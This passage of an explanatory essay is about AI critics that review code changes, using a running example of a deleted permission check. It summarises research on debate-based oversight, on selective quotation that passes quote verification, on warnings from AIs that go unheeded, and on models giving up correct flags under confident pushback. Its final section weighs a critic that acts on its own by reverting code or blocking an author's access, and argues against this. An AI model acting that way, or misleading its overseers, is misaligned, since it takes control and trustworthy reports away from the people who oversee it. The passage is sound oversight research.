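Later work suggests that the hidden text matters a good deal. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises research in which debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer without one when the debaters had no extra information. In the paper's own experiments, the debaters had no hidden text but were more capable than the judges. The debaters argued over little-known facts about science and technology, and the researchers arranged for about half the judges to start from a false general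 belief.

Human judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, while a single adviser did not help. AI judges had mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% in one setting, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

For Ruth's change, one model could argue that the deletion is safe and another that it isn't, with Hanna as the judge. This could work well if both models can read the gateway's settings. If they have only the diff, they can argue at length without discovering the gateway. They may also lack something the judge knows. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) points out that debaters answering a real user's question may need to ask about the user's situation and goals before they commit to an answer. Here, they would need Hanna to tell them about Europe.

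### What a verified quotation leaves out

The debaters in the story experiment could quote the text, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the original exactly. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) adapted this system and told its judges to distrust any quotation not marked as verified. Khan and colleagues think their results depend on verified evidence. Without it, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge could not tell.

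An exact match proves that the words are in the text, but not that the debater has interpreted them correctly. Suppose the gateway's manual reads, "The gateway checks permissions on all invoice requests. European requests will join in March." A debater could quote only the first sentence, and the program would verify the quote. The judge relies on the other debater to quote the second.

That opponent doesn't always do the job well. When human judges in the story experiment chose wrongly after a debate, the most common reason was that the debater with the right answer had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations. With a lone adviser, the most common reason was that the judge hadn't got the key quotations from an adviser arguing for the wrong answer. If Ruth and Owen settled something on an unrecorded call, neither side can quote it.

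### When nobody believes a warning

A party with private knowledge may also stay silent because it expects the other side to ignore it. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) analyses this mathematically, using a game in which an AI proposes an action and a human acts as its critic. The human knows how much she values each outcome, and the AI knows whether its proposal is safe. Both receive the same reward, so they want the same result.

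The AI chooses whether to go ahead ("play") or ask. The human chooses whether to trust the proposal or oversee it if the AI asks. She can't stop an action that the AI takes without asking.

In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is giving way, but the operator can't see this from the floor. An ask costs 100 units of reward, and stopping the robot has no further cost. These are the average results when the operator cares about toppled stacks:

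| What happens | Shelf is sound | Shelf is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Robot goes ahead | +430 | −840 |
| Robot asks, operator trusts it | +330 | −940 |
| Robot asks, operator stops it | −100 | −100 |

The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of danger. Her expected result from letting the robot go ahead is therefore:

0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49

If she doesn't treat a question from the robot as evidence of danger, she will trust the robot even when it asks. The robot can predict this, and asking would only increase the loss from 840 to 940, so it goes ahead without asking and the stack falls. Both players lose, even though the robot knew about the danger and she could have prevented the fall.

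Now suppose they both understand that the robot asks only when the shelf is failing. When it asks, the operator knows the danger is certain and stops the robot. The robot doesn't know whether she cares about toppled stacks, but it should ask if the chance that she does is above 100/840, or about 12%, whatever her earlier estimate of the danger. Without a credible signal, asking is worthwhile only if she also already thinks the chance of danger is above 430/1,270, or about 34%. The avoidable accidents happen when her estimate is lower than that.

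If a robot asked about every shelf, its questions would carry no information. The operator would stay at 30% and trust the robot each time, and each question would waste 100 units. The same could happen to a coding agent that knows about the European gap but works on a team whose agents ask for a review of every change, because Hanna would have learned to ignore the requests.

Trust can recover over repeated rounds. The operator may become more worried after seeing enough stacks fall, or the robot may ask even when it expects her to ignore it, so that she believes it next time. Tong proves results for each of these separately, under simplifying assumptions such as two possible types for each player, and does not work out the best combination. The biggest limitation for critics is the assumption that the robot and the operator share a reward, which leaves the robot no reason to lie. Ruth has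 a reason because she wants her change accepted, and so might an agent whose training rewarded it for getting changes accepted.

### Talking a critic out of a correct flag

A right of reply could let a persuasive author convince the critic to overlook a real fault. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tested eight models, all now old, on multiple-choice questions. After a model answered, the researchers challenged it with another model's answer. About half of the original answers were right, and whenever the original was wrong, the challenge was right.

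| Form of the challenge | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| A reply with only the new answer, formally worded | 16% | 32% |
| A reply with full reasoning | 45% | 66% |
| A reply saying only "The answer should be…" | 76% | 93% |
| Both answers side by side, for the model to judge | 31% | 56% |

The models gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones, but a blunt assertion with no reasoning swayed them more than a full argument did. In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly found that AI reviewers raised their scores for scientific papers by an average of 0.53 points out of 10 after confident replies with no new evidence.

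Whether replies make verdicts more accurate depends on how good the verdicts were to begin with. Let p be the share that were right. With Kim and Khashabi's rates for full reasoning, the change in accuracy is:

(1 − p) × 0.66 − p × 0.45

This is positive only if p is below about 60%. The earlier invented critic had 18 correct flags and about 87 false ones. The same rates would raise its precision from 17% to 25%, but it would also withdraw eight of its 18 correct flags. These figures assume that authors dispute every flag, which honest authors wouldn't do, and that their replies contain no fact the critic can check.

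How much a reply should move the critic depends on how often authors would say the same thing if it were false. In the earlier example, there was a 70% chance of a gateway and a 32% chance that the deletion was faulty. Suppose every author with a gateway mentions it when asked. If one in ten authors without a gateway also claims to have one, Ruth's reply should lower the chance of a fault to about 9%. If nine in ten would claim it, the chance should fall only to 30%.

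One counter-measure is to reconsider the flag in a new session, with the flag and the reply side by side. Kim and Khashabi found that this gave the best balance of good and bad changes of mind. But the models still gave up nearly a third of their right answers, and one of the eight gave way more often in this format than in conversation.

Under a stronger rule, the critic closes a flag only after testing the claim in Ruth's reply as it would test one in her notes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyses a person checking a model's claims in this way, using two error rates: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. If these were 20% and 10%, a false claim would survive one check at most 30% of the time and three independent checks at most 2.7% of the time. Three checks based on American accounts would not be independent,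 though, since all would miss the European gap.

If no test is possible, the critic can leave the decision to Hanna, but this takes her time, and Ruth might persuade her too. A company could also give a second model access to the repository and have it argue against the reply. Without that second model, Ruth is the only informed party the judge hears from, much like the lone adviser in the debate experiments.

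### Writing for the critic

Ruth's team can also answer the question before the critic asks it. Many AI coding tools read guidance files, plain text files in a repository with standing instructions and background. OpenAI's reviewer reads AGENTS.md files, which can apply to a whole repository or to one package within it. One line would be enough for Ruth's change: "The gateway checks permissions on all invoice requests except those from European customers, which still bypass it."

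This states a fact rather than a rule, which the earlier tests of safety judges suggest a critic may accept more readily.

The effort of writing down a fact is easier to justify for some facts than for others. In the earlier example, a false alarm wasted 15 minutes in total. If Ruth needs two minutes to explain the gateway in her description, the note saves time on average when it has more than a 13% chance of preventing a false alarm. A line in the guidance file might take ten minutes to write and agree on, but it would save more time than that the first time it prevented a false alarm.

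The harder part is knowing what to write in the file, and the critic's mistakes can help. Each time a reply shows that a flag was false, someone can add the missing fact so nobody has to explain it again.

Someone also has to keep the file up to date. If the European gateway starts in March and nobody edits the line, the critic will raise false alarms about Europe. An outdated assurance is worse, because a critic that relies on it may pass a dangerous change. Putting a date and a responsible person next to each line would help. The critic should also use the version of the file from before the change it is reviewing. Otherwise, an author could delete a permission check and add a line excusing the deletion in the same change.

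### Acting on suspicion

A critic with tools could act on its judgment by restoring the deleted lines itself or blocking Ruth's access to the repository. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) describes how Anthropic wants its general-access Claude models to behave. It lists limited knowledge, including of the context in which a model is working, among the main causes of unsafe AI behaviour, alongside harmful values and a lack of wisdom.

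They also give a model's "limited understanding of context" as one reason people must be able to oversee and correct it. Claude should not undermine that oversight even when it is confident in its reasoning. But they reject help that is "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt".

For Ruth's change, these principles favour telling Hanna plainly about the possible security hole and what the critic couldn't see, then leaving the decision to her. They count against quietly overriding Ruth on the basis of six deleted lines. Anthropic says some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution, so a company shouldn't assume a purpose-built critic will follow it.
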